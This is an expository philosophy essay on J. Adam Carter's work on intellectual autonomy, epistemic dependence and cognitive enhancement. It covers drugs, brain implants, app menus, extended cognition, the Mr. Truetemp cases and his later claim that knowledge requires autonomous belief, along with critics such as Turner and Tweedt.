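# J. Adam Carter on intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement

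## Carter's question and the ideas behind it

Intellectual autonomy is the disposition to govern one's own thinking. A person who has it chooses which questions to take up, weighs what she hears, and forms and revises her beliefs herself. Philosophers have praised the trait since the Enlightenment, and teachers appeal to it when they tell students to think for themselves. But people come to know most things by relying on doctors, textbooks, search engines and one another. Philosophers call this reliance epistemic dependence ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge), and it is in tension with intellectual autonomy.

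J. Adam Carter is an epistemologist, a philosopher who studies knowledge. He has worked at the University of Glasgow since 2017 and has been a professor there since 2023, according to Academia Europaea's *J. Adam Carter*. The University of Glasgow's *Professor J Adam Carter* page lists virtue epistemology, know-how and the epistemology of AI among his fields. He asks how much of our mental work we can hand to other people, devices or drugs and still think for ourselves. In *Autonomy, Cognitive Offloading, and Education*, Carter (2018) phrases the question as "how much cognitive outsourcing is too much".

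Carter gave his main answer a little earlier, in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* (2017). He argued that the danger lies in how we depend on a thing, whatever the thing is and whatever our reason for using it. The journal *Synthese* accepted the paper on 31 August 2017 for a special issue on epistemic dependence, put it online that year and printed it in 2020, so it may be dated either 2017 or 2020. Its examples are smart drugs, antidepressants, brain implants and the menus of options that search apps show their users. It does not discuss chatbots. Carter has since written *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), on whether knowledge itself requires autonomy, and a book with the philosopher Neil Levy that came out in October 2026. Carter and Levy's joint project, as presented on the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* page, is still largely about the old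 puzzle of how to reconcile depending on others with governing ourselves.

### Why total self-reliance fails

One possible answer to "how much?" is "nothing at all". Carter draws on three famous defenders of independent thought to describe a person who would live by that answer.

David Hume gave other people's word a lower standing than perception and memory. He held that a person is justified in believing someone only with support from her own senses and memory. Immanuel Kant, in his 1784 essay on enlightenment, described immaturity as the inability to use one's intelligence without another's guidance, and blamed it on a lack of courage when the cause is not a lack of intelligence. Ralph Waldo Emerson went further than either in "Self-Reliance" (1841), where he treated other people's opinions as a threat to individuality and admired the man who keeps "the independence of solitude" in the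 middle of a crowd.

On the strongest reading of all three, an autonomous thinker never trusts anyone uncritically, never lets another person guide her reason, and actively makes sure that nobody's opinions shape her. Carter denies that such complete independence is a virtue. On nearly any account, a trait of mind is good to have because of some connection to true belief, knowledge or understanding. Theorists disagree about the connection (some require a motive to seek these goods, others a record of getting them), but this thinker has cut herself off from most of them. Thomas Reid made a similar objection to Hume in 1764, arguing that people who had to find their own reasons for believing what others tell them could not find reasons for a thousandth part of it.

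In a slogan modelled on Kant, Carter says that self-direction without a suitable stock of knowledge is "empty", and knowledge without self-direction is "blind". The first part describes someone who lives in near isolation, free of influence, and lacks the knowledge she would need to inquire well. The second describes someone who has built up an impressive store of facts by deferring to others but cannot work out, without more help, what to look into next. Isolation damages the first person's self-direction as well as limiting her knowledge, because someone who knows very little has little to guide her inquiries.

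Nobody defends this composite thinker, and Carter does not claim that Hume, Kant or Emerson did. Hume let people believe testimony when their own experience supported it. The philosopher Joseph Shieber would limit Kant's advice to philosophical, moral and mathematical matters. The ideal does appear in the recent literature, mostly as a target of criticism. Matheson and Lougheed, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy, quote two philosophers who took autonomy to mean this kind of self-sufficiency and criticized it. John Hardwig wrote in 1985 that pursuing it on every subject would leave him with crude, untested and therefore irrational beliefs. Elizabeth Fricker wrote in 2006 that a being like us who tried to live that way would have to be paranoid, severely lacking in cognitive ability or deeply incoherent.

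Carter agrees with them about the facts but draws a different conclusion. Fricker thinks autonomy, understood as self-sufficiency, has no real value for creatures like us, while Carter thinks self-sufficiency was a bad account of autonomy in the first place. This may look like a disagreement about a word, and there is something to be said for Fricker's use of it. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson calls the self-sufficient type the Maverick, and admits that it sounds wrong to tell a Maverick who should listen more to "be more autonomous". He responds by separating the trait of autonomy from the virtue. The Maverick lacks the virtue because he has too much of the trait, much as a rash person lacks the virtue of courage. Matheson thinks the advice sounds odd because most of us err in the other direction, towards the extreme he calls the Codependent, who defers to others even about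 whom to defer to. This reply seems good enough to let Carter keep the word "autonomy".

Even if we need not know everything first-hand, we might still worry that skills weaken when we hand them over, and that we should therefore keep using them. In a later blog post, *Brainpower*, Carter responds with examples of lost skills that nobody misses. In ancient Rome, some people trained themselves to remember entire books of verse, which they recited for payment or as servants. Until around the early 1970s, many office jobs required speed on the comptometer, a mechanical calculator that its operator had to keep pace with in her head. Hardly anyone can do either now, and it is not obvious that we know less as a result.

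He then imagines a virus that corrupts human memories within a few days. The people who cope have good digital diaries and are in the habit of using them. Someone who keeps everything in her head is therefore also at risk, and Carter wants us to ask how much unaided thinking is too much, as well as the usual question about dependence. The story does not show that the two risks are equally large. Network failures are more common than memory viruses, and Carter says only that the two questions are "perhaps" equally relevant.

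### Reliance up to a limit

If neither extreme is acceptable, Carter needs a way to tell when dependence becomes excessive. He starts from Robert Roberts and Jay Wood's 2007 book *Intellectual Virtues*, which contains what Matheson calls perhaps the central account of autonomy as an intellectual virtue. For Roberts and Wood, an autonomous person accepts the proper kind of regulation by others. Carter uses this account to assess Hume, Kant and Emerson. He agrees with Hume that blind trust is open to criticism, but holds that plenty of trust is not blind. In his view, Kant and Emerson's criticism of outsourcing is right only where outsourcing undermines a person's capacity to direct her own thinking.

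Carter calls autonomy a virtue of self-regulation in how we acquire and maintain beliefs. He holds that a virtuously autonomous person must rely on others and hand over mental tasks to gain knowledge, "up until the point" where doing so would make her lose the capacity for self-direction. On this view, someone who relies on others too little falls short of autonomy as a virtue, just as someone who relies on them too much does.

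The limit protects a capacity, so we can't tell whether someone has crossed it by counting the tasks she has handed over. A person might hand over most of her arithmetic, navigation and record-keeping and still be firmly in charge of what she investigates, while someone who hands over only the choice of what to investigate might lose much more. We need a test for when the capacity is gone.

Roberts and Wood propose a test that separates guidance a person has understood and made her own from guidance that remains "alien" to her. Matheson thinks the test fails, because indoctrination also works by getting people to make ideas their own. He borrows a case from Marina Oshana in which Harriet is content to be subservient to her husband, but only because the people around her have reinforced her belief that she is his inferior. She follows principles she has fully absorbed and resists voices that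 are alien to her, including those of the women's movement, yet she is not autonomous. Matheson adds that anyone who listened only to voices she already endorsed would end up in an echo chamber.

These objections don't apply directly to Carter, because he borrows the general idea without committing himself to any detailed account of autonomy. He therefore needs a test of his own. He approaches it through what he calls agential disconnect, in which a person's agency is separated from the way she forms and keeps her beliefs. The familiar cause is relying too heavily on other people's opinions, but Carter is more interested in disconnect caused by gadgets and medicine.

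### Enhancement and therapy

Cognitive enhancement uses technology or medicine to raise the mental capacities of healthy people, while therapeutic improvement uses the same means to correct or slow a mental defect or illness. Donepezil is therapeutic when an Alzheimer's patient takes it. Modafinil can be used for either purpose, since doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy and healthy people take it to concentrate better. Whether a drug counts as enhancement or therapy therefore depends on the condition of the person taking it and on what she takes it for. Carter allows for borderline cases, where it is unclear what normal functioning amounts to.

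Carter counts as cognitive enhancement drugs, neural implants, direct links between brain and computer, and to some extent genetic engineering. He also includes phones and laptops, which he calls cognitive scaffolding because they complement the abilities we were born with. Cognitive offloading is giving such a tool a task that one would otherwise do oneself. In all the forms of enhancement he discusses, a person's own biological faculties contribute less to her thinking than they did before. Enhancement is therefore an extreme form of epistemic dependence, which makes it a good test of his limit.

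Much of the large existing literature on whether enhancement is a good idea concerned human dignity, or whether an achievement means anything once a drug has removed the obstacles. Carter leaves those disputes to the ethicists. Critics had also argued that enhancement violates people's autonomy. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) replied in *Autonomy and Enhancement* that autonomy might itself be something we can enhance, and they looked to reasoning as an element common to many mainstream accounts of autonomy. Carter also concludes that some enhancements can support autonomy, but he focuses on intellectual autonomy and argues from the theory of knowledge.

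### Mr. Truetemp's thermometer

In the 1970s Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process. The theory is appealing because it seems to explain why eyesight, which is usually accurate, gives us knowledge and guesswork does not.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 case of Mr. Truetemp is a problem for Goldman's condition. Mr. Truetemp does not know that he has a thermometer in his head. It causes him to form reliably true beliefs about the temperature around him, so he satisfies the condition. Yet it seems wrong to say that he knows the temperature, and Carter agrees with Lehrer that he does not. This verdict rests on intuition, so a determined reliabilist could reject it, but she would then have to accept that Mr. Truetemp's hunches are knowledge even though he cannot account for them.

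Virtue reliabilists, such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco, also require reliability, but they add that it must belong to the knower. They hold that knowledge is a success we can credit to the knower's own abilities. An archer deserves credit when she hits the target through skill, but not when a gust of wind blows a bad shot into it. Greco calls the abilities that count cognitive character. Mr. Truetemp's thermometer is not part of his cognitive character, so he does not deserve the credit when he gets the temperature right.

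Carter wants to use this account of credit to explain self-direction, but credit and self-direction are not obviously the same thing. Matheson distinguishes faculty virtues, such as good eyesight or a good memory, from character virtues, such as intellectual humility, which people acquire and which involve caring about the truth. Virtue reliabilism developed around faculties, whereas Matheson treats autonomy as a matter of character. A woman with excellent eyesight can take full credit for what she sees while somebody else decides where she looks. For Carter's approach to work, the conditions under which a belief is to her credit have to help explain who is directing her thinking, and that depends on how well they sort the actual cases of drugs, implants and search menus.

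### Thinking outside the head

Virtue reliabilists also need to explain what it would take for a device to become part of someone's cognitive character, a question the thermometer example doesn't answer. To help answer it, Carter draws on extended cognition, the view in philosophy of mind that a thinking process can include things outside the body.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for the view in 1998 using the parity principle. According to this principle, if a part of the world functions during a task in a way that we would not hesitate to call part of our thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of our thinking. Its function matters, regardless of where it is or what it is made of. Their best-known example is Otto, whose biological memory is failing and who stores and looks up information in a notebook instead.

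Carter and Gordon (2017), in *What is Google Doing to Us?*, update the example with a person who stores every new piece of information in a phone, looks it up there when needed, and gradually stops using biological memory. By the parity principle, that person's memories are now in the phone, and Carter and Gordon call denying this "bioprejudice". They use this argument to challenge the conclusion that Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil drew from nine experiments in 2015. People who had searched the internet for explanations later rated themselves as better able to answer questions on an unrelated topic, even when the experimenters controlled for time, content and features of the search. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that searchers mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. Carter and Gordon reply that this assumes personal knowledge has to be in the head, and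 that if cognition extends, some of the apparent mistakes are not mistakes. They claim this only for "some cases", and the reply is indeed limited, because a search engine full of pages a person has never read resembles a memory much less than a phone containing what she put there.

Extended cognition has well-known critics, including Frederick Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert, and much of Carter's argument depends on their being wrong. The most damaging position for him is epistemic individualism, the thesis that a belief's standing as justified or as knowledge depends only on biological properties of the believer. If that is true, no device can become part of a person's agency in the way he needs. Carter answers, following Jesper Kallestrup and Duncan Pritchard, that individualists cannot adequately explain even ordinary knowledge from testimony. That is a fair objection to individualism,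 but it is not enough to establish extended agency, because my belief can owe its standing partly to a reliable informant without the informant becoming part of my mind.

The cases of Mr. Truetemp and Otto show that an item's location does little to determine whether it is part of a person's cognition. Mr. Truetemp's thermometer is inside his skull but is not part of his cognitive character, while Otto's notebook is outside his skull but arguably is part of his thinking. Defenders of extended cognition therefore need some other way to rule things out, since a gadget that someone consults now and then should not count as part of her mind. Pritchard noticed in 2010 that virtue reliabilists face a very similar question about the thermometer, and suggested that the same answer might work for both, namely that the item has to be integrated into the person's cognitive character. Carter adopts this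 suggestion along with three conditions: the person must have the item available much as she has her own memory, trust it by default, and have good grounds for seeing it as reliable.

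## When enhancement undermines self-direction, and when it does not

Carter builds his argument around a puzzle about two drugs. Donepezil slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, a chemical that helps nerve cells send messages and that Alzheimer's patients have too little of. Battleday and Brem concluded in a 2015 review that modafinil improves attention, learning and executive functions in healthy people who are not sleep-deprived, especially on complex tasks. Two studies from 2014 suggest that modafinil also makes people less creative while they are taking it.

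Modafinil and Donepezil both affect how well a person thinks and what she thinks about. But a healthy person who lets Modafinil shape her mental life seems to give up some self-direction, while Donepezil seems, if anything, to help an Alzheimer's patient keep hers. The size of the effect doesn't explain this difference, because without Donepezil the patient would decline faster, and that would change her mental life far more than losing some extra concentration would change a healthy person's.

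Carter is not satisfied with the more tempting explanation, that Donepezil treats an illness while Modafinil takes people beyond normal health. He replies that it only raises the harder question of why going beyond normal health should have anything to do with governing one's own thinking. He looks for a better explanation in three cases where enhancement seems to cause agential disconnect.

### Implants, menus and moods

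In *The Internet of Us* (2016), the philosopher Michael Lynch imagined a society in which people have smartphones wired into their brains and can look anything up just by thinking. He called the technology neuromedia. After several generations, a disaster destroys the communication grid, and people experience the loss as if they had gone blind. Carter links the story to what psychologists call learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after repeatedly finding that they have no control over their surroundings.

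Milder cases already exist. Roger McKinlay, a former president of the Royal Institute of Navigation, wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that in simulation tests, drivers who rely on satellite navigation are more likely than map users to pass the same place twice without noticing. As their sense of direction gets worse, they rely on the device more. In the extreme case, a person can't direct her own thinking without the device even if she tries.

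The next case comes from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, who observed that people given a menu of choices rarely ask what is missing from it or what its provider wants. Suppose you are visiting a new town and pick one of five activities that the review app Yelp suggests. When you search for more information about it, Google's autocomplete offers another menu, and you pick again. You end up with new beliefs and the impression that your own preferences led you to them, although designers you never met strongly influenced your choices.

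Carter gives two reasons why technology deserves special attention, even though menus and framing existed long before phones. People now hand over so many of their searches to technology that they take in far more of these influences than before, and the influences reflect other people's interests and can be deliberately manipulative.

The last case concerns emotions such as curiosity, which some epistemologists, including Christopher Hookway and Catherine Elgin, think help us inquire well. If a drug produces the curiosity, the inquiry may not seem to be the person's own. Felicitas Kraemer argued in 2011 that an emotion is authentic when the person feels it to be hers, whatever caused it. On this view, a patient on the antidepressant Prozac who says she feels like herself for the first time may be right.

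Carter doubts this feeling is a reliable guide. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found in 2014 that people tend to assume the true self is fundamentally good. Carter infers that people are more likely to count an emotion as part of their true self if they like it, and mood-enhancing drugs tend to produce emotions that people like. Someone on such a drug may therefore think she is directing her inquiries when she isn't.

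This inference is weaker than the other two. The experiments concerned what people judge to be morally good, and an emotion can be pleasant without being morally good. Even if we are biased towards calling pleasant emotions our own, they may still be our own. Kraemer could also reply that an emotion's authenticity depends only on how it feels, in which case the person on the drug has made no mistake.

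### A shared failure of ownership

Carter argues that the three cases have the same underlying cause, a lack of cognitive integration. He gives examples of how a tool or drug can miss each of the three conditions on integration:

- **Accessibility.** Someone who only occasionally carries a phone, or takes a smart drug irregularly, does not have it available enough.
- **Automatic endorsement.** Carter's example is a device that turns camera images into touch on the tongue, so that a blind person can perceive her surroundings. If she doesn't trust it by default, as most people trust their eyes, she has not integrated it.
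- **Cognitive ownership.** If scientists secretly fitted a blind person with the tongue device, she would have no grounds for seeing it as reliable, and would be in the same position as Mr. Truetemp.

The people in all three cases fail the ownership condition, though for different reasons. Neuromedia users know they have implants, but they have relied on the implants so heavily that their other ways of finding things out have wasted away. They could learn whether neuromedia is reliable only by consulting it. Carter compares this to reading in a legal text that its laws are legal.

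The person who follows menus has a different problem, because she believes that she owns her inquiry. Her preferences played some part, but with another app or a different menu she might have formed very different beliefs, so she claims more ownership than she is entitled to. Carter treats the emotion case the same way. Some people who take mood-enhancing drugs have no idea how the drug affects their thinking, and they fail the condition as the menu user does. He allows that others may meet it.

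He then changes each case so that the person is still enhanced but meets the ownership condition. In the new version of Lynch's story, people keep up other ways of forming beliefs and use them to check their implants. They resemble an "enlightened" Mr. Truetemp who knows about his thermometer and can monitor it with his other faculties. The enlightened menu user learns how her apps tend to steer her and how to avoid being steered against her other preferences. Almashat and colleagues showed in 2008 that people can learn to resist framing effects in medical decisions. The person on the mood-enhancing drug learns to correct for her bias towards pleasant emotions. Carter finds no clear agential disconnect in any of these versions and concludes that enhancement was not the problem.

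The comparison in the neuromedia case changes two things at once. People who keep up their other skills own their implants, but they are also no longer helpless without them, so we can't tell which change restored their self-direction. To separate the two, imagine people who would be lost if neuromedia failed but have excellent evidence that it is reliable, from engineers who test it independently. While it worked, they would seem to govern their own thinking as well as sighted people do, and sighted people would also be lost if they suddenly went blind.

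I think this supports Carter's view that ownership matters more than helplessness, although it also suggests that people don't always need to do the checking themselves. In his later post *Brainpower*, Carter similarly says that a general rule of "use it or lose it" can't explain whatever worries us about people addicted to neuromedia.

Epistemic individualists, who tie a belief's standing to the believer's biology, would deny that even a well-monitored implant can be part of a person's agency. But Carter's verdicts about self-direction could hold even if the individualists are right and extended cognition is false. The enlightened Mr. Truetemp is much like a scientist reading an instrument that she has calibrated. Such a scientist directs her own inquiry whether or not the instrument is part of her mind.

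### Back to the two drugs

Carter can explain why Modafinil seemed more threatening than Donepezil. The more a drug changes the way someone forms and keeps beliefs, the more integration it needs. Modafinil is meant to cause new changes, and a first-time user probably doesn't know what it is doing to her thinking, which puts her close to the original Mr. Truetemp. If she pays attention over time, she learns how well she thinks on the drug and can come to own the results. Donepezil is meant to prevent changes, so a patient has much less to get used to.

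Therapeutic drugs can also undermine a patient's autonomy, even when they do what her doctor prescribed them for. Doctors prescribe Xanax for anxiety, and it can help anxious people concentrate. But it can also cause memory loss, and in extreme cases it stops people from forming new memories. Because people with memory loss often deny that they have it, a patient may not realize that the drug is affecting what she believes.

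Carter is now comparing a person's thinking on each drug with her thinking before she took it. This differs from the explanation he rejected at the start, that Modafinil simply has a larger effect, though the two may sound alike. In that earlier discussion he compared life on the drug with life without it.

The new comparison works for real Donepezil, but it works less well for "Donepezil-Extra", an imaginary drug in one of Carter's notes that halts Alzheimer's and reverses its symptoms, even in severe cases. This drug would change a patient's thinking enormously, yet hardly anyone would see it as a threat to her autonomy. Carter could reply that getting back an old way of thinking doesn't count as a new change. But in another note he says that the standards are lower for Donepezil because any changes it causes are accidental, whereas an enhancement is meant to cause them. This makes the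 drug's purpose matter again, although he concluded that it doesn't. His account is more consistent if only the amount of unfamiliar change counts.

In *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, Carter argues that freely choosing to take a drug is not enough to make its effects one's own. He was responding to Ernest Sosa, who had written that athletes' dispositions to succeed stop being real competences once drugs enhance them. If the same is true of thinking, nobody can gain knowledge with the help of Modafinil, a conclusion Carter finds too strict.

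But he also describes a case where free choice doesn't help. An angel offers Norman a pill that will give him a true belief about where the President is whenever he wonders about it, and will also make him forget the angel. Norman takes it. The next day he believes that the President is in Boston but has no idea why. He made an informed choice, but it would be irresponsible of him to keep the belief. A Modafinil user is better placed, because she can watch for side effects such as dizziness or unusual thoughts and stop trusting her conclusions when she notices them. Ownership therefore depends on what a person understands when she forms the belief, and her earlier consent can't replace that understanding.

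A mild enhancement may require very little ownership. In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard (2019) describe Moddy, who takes Modafinil, stays focused slightly longer than usual and solves a mathematical problem she would otherwise have given up on. They were answering critics such as Michael Sandel, who thinks that the more an achievement depends on enhancement, the more our admiration shifts from the athlete to his pharmacist. Carter and Pritchard argue that Moddy still deserves much of the credit, since an unskilled mathematician on the same drug would make little progress. Nothing in their example requires her to have studied the drug's effects. If that is right, ordinary Modafinil use probably poses little threat to autonomy.

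### Trust and vigilance

Two of Carter's requirements seem to conflict. Automatic endorsement means not normally questioning a tool's output, while the enlightened users keep their autonomy by being vigilant. Two years before Carter's paper, Clark raised a general version of this problem in *What ‘Extended Me’ Knows*, for anyone who combines virtue epistemology with the extended mind. If a tool works so smoothly that it seems like part of a person's mind, she is not aware of it as a tool and can hardly use any skill in judging it. Clark's solution is that much of the checking happens below awareness. That may be enough for knowledge, but it is less helpful for autonomy, which the person herself is supposed to exercise.

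Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, challenge the assumption that a tool has to go unnoticed to be part of the mind. If they are right, a tool can be part of someone's mind even while they monitor it. Carter can also distinguish trusting something by default from trusting it unconditionally. We don't question each thing we see, but we stop relying on our eyes in thick fog. Similarly, the Modafinil user who watches for side effects trusts the drug by default but not unconditionally.

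This answer works when a tool gives some sign that it is going wrong. But a menu that leaves out the best option looks just like one that doesn't, so a person who wants to resist it has to keep asking what is missing. Automatic endorsement rules out this kind of scrutiny. This scrutiny makes the app less integrated, but the person is surely more autonomous than someone who accepts every menu. It seems to me that Carter should give up automatic endorsement as a condition on autonomy. He would lose little by doing so, since he explains all three of his problem cases by a lack of ownership.

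Carter later moved some way in this direction. In *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, he and Kallestrup give up the search for conditions that every integrated tool must meet and treat integration as a matter of degree. A tool is more integrated the more conditions it satisfies, and some conditions matter more in particular cases. A tool that someone scrutinizes could therefore still be fairly well integrated. If self-direction also comes in degrees, there may be no exact point at which a person has handed over too much.

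Carter and Kallestrup also separate accepting that a device exists from accepting that it is reliable. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's whose family has a memory chip put into his brain while he sleeps. The chip works perfectly, and he believes he is using his own memory. In their view, the chip can be part of his thinking, but he doesn't know the information it supplies because he is unaware of where it comes from. Neuromedia users, by contrast, know about their implants and lack only independent grounds for trusting them.

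### How much the user has to understand

In a note, Carter says that ownership may sometimes require only seeing that a resource is reliable and having "some rough conception" of what it is reliable at. This seems easy to satisfy, since Lynch's neuromedia users surely have a rough conception of what their implants do. But Carter objects to where they got that conception, so he can consistently ask for a rough understanding that rests on independent grounds.

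The menu user is a harder case. Suppose she has eaten dozens of good meals on Yelp's recommendation and has learned from them roughly what the app is good at. By the standard in Carter's note, she should own the results. Yet Carter says she doesn't, because she is unaware of how the menu steers her. He therefore needs a higher standard for tools that steer people, one that requires a person to know something about how the tool influences her choices as well as how often it is right.

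Other philosophers require much less for knowledge. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology*, Duncan Pritchard holds that a child could gain knowledge through night-vision glasses without reflecting on them. Autonomy could still require more, since the child may know that there is a fox in the garden but have no say in where she looks.

The demand for independent grounds can also be challenged. We can't check our memories without relying on memory at some point, yet few would say this makes us less autonomous. If a tool's function is what matters, it is unclear why an implant should have to meet a stricter standard. Carter and Kallestrup suggest a possible answer in a note. Following Peter Graham, they say that perception has a special status because it has persisted partly by forming true beliefs, while an implant is a new addition. This is plausible for Mr.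 Truetemp, but less so for a society that has used neuromedia for generations because it kept giving people true beliefs.

A further objection is that someone can own a tool's answers and still let the tool determine which questions she asks. For example, a woman might check a news app's accuracy, learn how it selects stories and happily let it determine what she reads about every day. She would seem to meet every condition on integration, but she would have handed over the part of thinking that Carter most wants to protect. In his slogan, knowledge is "blind" when the person who has it can't work out what to look into next.

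Carter's best reply is that the enlightened menu user knows how to avoid the app's influence when it conflicts with her other preferences. If the woman could take over the selection whenever she wanted, she has kept the capacity for self-direction and chooses not to use it. This is reasonable, but it assumes she has some preferences that the app didn't give her. After ten years of reading what it picks, she may have few left. So ownership of a tool doesn't guarantee self-direction, and Carter would also need to require that a person can still form questions of her own.

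### Turner's doubt about passive users

Carter shows at most that people could use neuromedia and remain autonomous. Turner (2022), in *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance*, doubts that many would. He argues that intellectual virtues need sustained mental activity to develop and survive, and that offloading reduces this activity. Too much offloading makes people passive and can therefore stunt these virtues. Whether offloading is excessive depends on how often people use a tool and for how many kinds of task. A calculator is harmless because we use it occasionally and for one kind of task, whereas people could use neuromedia constantly and for almost everything.

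Turner applies this to intellectual perseverance, the disposition to overcome obstacles in pursuit of one's intellectual goals. He imagines John, a student whose mind wanders whenever work gets difficult. John has a paper to write, and his implant finds the sources, condenses them and produces an outline. He now gets more done and daydreams less, but Turner says that he has only become more efficient, not more persevering. Because the implant removes the obstacles, John can't learn to overcome them.

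Carter has an answer to part of this. Turner reports that Carter, in his 2018 paper on education, pointed out that offloading can't go "all the way down", because somebody still has to manage the gadgets. Turner accepts this but thinks that managing a gadget usually takes little effort compared with the work it replaces, and that people will offload more of the managing too.

He also accepts that a well-integrated device might extend a person's autonomy, and limits his argument to devices that people have not made part of their intellectual character. But he worries that integration itself takes diligence and conscientiousness, the sort of traits that heavy offloading weakens. The people who most need to check their implants would then be the least likely to do so. This is a serious problem for Carter's claim that the way we depend on technology "remains largely in our own hands".

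Turner presents this only as a risk. He notes that people who drive to work still go running, and that neuromedia users might likewise set themselves mental exercises or hand over only the dull tasks. Carter and Pritchard are more hopeful, and expect someone who finds mathematical puzzles easier on a drug to move on to harder ones. Neither side has measured what heavy users do. This probably varies from person to person, and John, who avoided difficult work before he had an implant, seems unlikely to seek it out now.

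## Whether knowledge requires autonomous belief

In the 2017 paper, Carter treats autonomy as a virtue of thinkers. Someone who knows many facts but can't direct her own inquiries lacks this virtue, though her "blind" knowledge is still knowledge. In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), he makes the stronger claim that a belief must be autonomous to be knowledge.

The two claims concern different kinds of autonomy. Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, distinguishes the autonomy of a whole person from that of a single belief, and leaves open how the two are related. The person with "blind" knowledge has autonomous beliefs by Carter's later definition, although she has little of the virtue. Nobody forced those beliefs on her, and she could drop any of them if she found a mistake. Far fewer people therefore fail the new condition, but those who do lose more.

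### Engineering knowledge

Carter's interest in extended cognition leads to a puzzle, which Pritchard sets out in "Extended Knowledge and Autonomous Belief" (2023). If a thinking process can include a device, so can a process that produces knowledge. Engineers could then install a process that meets every requirement for knowledge, and so "engineer" knowledge into someone. The result doesn't look like real knowledge, because the process bypasses the person's own agency.

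Carter explores the puzzle through new versions of Mr. Truetemp and his hidden thermometer. Lehrer and William Alston thought that Truetemp lacks knowledge because he lacks some further belief. Lehrer required him to believe that the process behind his temperature beliefs is reliable, while Alston required only a belief that could serve as a good reason. Carter imagines a deluxe device that makes Truetemp believe that it is 104 degrees, makes him believe whatever Lehrer or Alston would require, and hypnotizes him into basing the first belief on the second. Carter argues that if one forced belief isn't knowledge, supporting it with another forced belief doesn't make it knowledge.

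Greco and Pritchard argue instead that Truetemp lacks knowledge because the thermometer isn't integrated with the rest of his thinking. Greco adds that a way of forming beliefs is integrated only if it is sensitive to the person's other ways of forming them. Carter responds by imagining a "super-deluxe" device that rewires Truetemp's brain. His temperature beliefs now respond to the rest of his thinking, but only because the device controls the rest of his thinking too.

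This last case is also a problem for Carter's earlier view that the subject lacks knowledge because the thermometer is not cognitively integrated. If engineers can install the integration along with the thermometer, something else must explain the lack of knowledge.

Carter thinks we could construct a similar case for any condition that concerns getting at the truth. That leaves three options: find a condition that no device could satisfy, accept that Truetemp knows, or add a different kind of condition to knowledge. Carter takes the third option and adds autonomy.

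Carter's argument depends on our still having the intuition that Truetemp doesn't know in the super-deluxe case, where that intuition is weaker than in the original. In a 2022 review of the book, also titled *Autonomous knowledge*, Tweedt compares the device to an artificial heart. We say that someone with an artificial heart pumps blood, so perhaps someone whose implant works together with the rest of his mind has knowledge. Tweedt says Carter gives no reason to rule this out.

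### What makes a belief autonomous

Carter next rejects internalism about autonomy, the view that a belief's autonomy depends only on the believer's present psychology. In his example, Ann and Beth have identical minds, and both believe that Cicero's scribe was named Tiro. Ann read it in a book, while Beth believes it because scientists brainwashed her to match Ann. Carter says that only Ann's belief is autonomous, so the difference must come from something other than their present psychology.

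John Christman, writing about autonomy in general, offers one alternative. He imagines a woman who has rejected many of the habits she got from a childhood abuser but doesn't know that the same person taught her the piano, which she loves. For Christman, her piano playing isn't autonomous, because she would feel alienated from it if she learned where it came from.

Carter argues that this test fails for knowledge. Suppose that when Truetemp was a child, a meteorologist treated him badly, and he now feels alienated from a belief because he got it from a meteorologist. He can still know what the expert told him. Or suppose he is enthusiastic about merging humans with machines and is delighted to learn about his implant. His enthusiasm doesn't turn the implant's output into knowledge.

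Carter instead adapts two conditions from Alfred Mele's work on moral responsibility. In the final version, a belief is autonomous unless both of these are true:

- The person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences.
- As a result, she can't easily enough give it up.

Carter added "pre-empted" to cover a device that surgeons install in infancy, before the person has any competences to bypass. "Easily enough" deals with remote possibilities, such as a bolt of lightning that rewires Truetemp's brain and frees him of the belief.

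Carter takes the word "competences" from Ernest Sosa, for whom a competence is a disposition to succeed when one is in good shape and well situated. Schwengerer's *Partially Autonomous Belief* quotes a case from Carter's book in which an enhancement team wants to implant facts about aeronautics in Julian's head and lets him veto any he doesn't accept. Julian is extremely drunk and approves them all. He uses his mind in a sense, but not competently, so the implants still bypass his competences.

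Autonomy therefore depends mainly on how someone acquired a belief, but under the second condition it also depends on what she can do about the belief now. A belief is non-autonomous only if it meets both conditions, so it is autonomous if it fails either one. I can't give up my belief that two and two make four, but I came to it competently, so it is autonomous. An implanted belief can also be autonomous if its owner can give it up. Carter imagines a Truetemp who could easily drop his temperature belief, but who examines it freely, learns that the device is reliable and keeps it. Carter thinks this Truetemp may well know the temperature.

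Consenting to the device isn't enough, just as it wasn't for Norman, who chose to take the angel's pill. A driver who chose to take hallucinogenic drugs is morally responsible for the crash she causes, while a driver drugged by force isn't. But if Truetemp had paid the surgeon to experiment on him, he would be no closer to knowing the temperature. Carter concludes that we can't apply a theory of autonomy made for moral responsibility to knowledge without changing it.

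### Autonomy without justification, and the reverse

Carter holds that a belief can be justified without being autonomous, and vice versa. Sylvan points out in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge* that Carter also makes the bolder claim that autonomy neither entails nor follows from "any epistemic condition on knowledge".

The deluxe device is Carter's example of justification without autonomy, since Truetemp has good reasons for his belief but the device forced them on him. Autonomy without justification is easier to find. A woman who believes her horoscope but would drop the prediction as soon as a friend questioned it has an autonomous belief but no good reason for it.

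But in a note to the 2020 chapter, Carter says there is "good reason to think" that justified belief requires autonomous belief too. If so, half of the independence claim is false, and the argument from the deluxe device is weaker. The device could no longer give Truetemp a justified belief, so his lack of justification could explain why he doesn't know.

### Skills from a chip

Carter extends the condition to know-how. Suppose a chip in a man's skull causes him to make a good chess move, and he doesn't know why he made it. According to Tweedt, Carter says that this man doesn't know how to play the move, even if the chip is reliable. Know-how requires a skill that the person has acquired in the right way.

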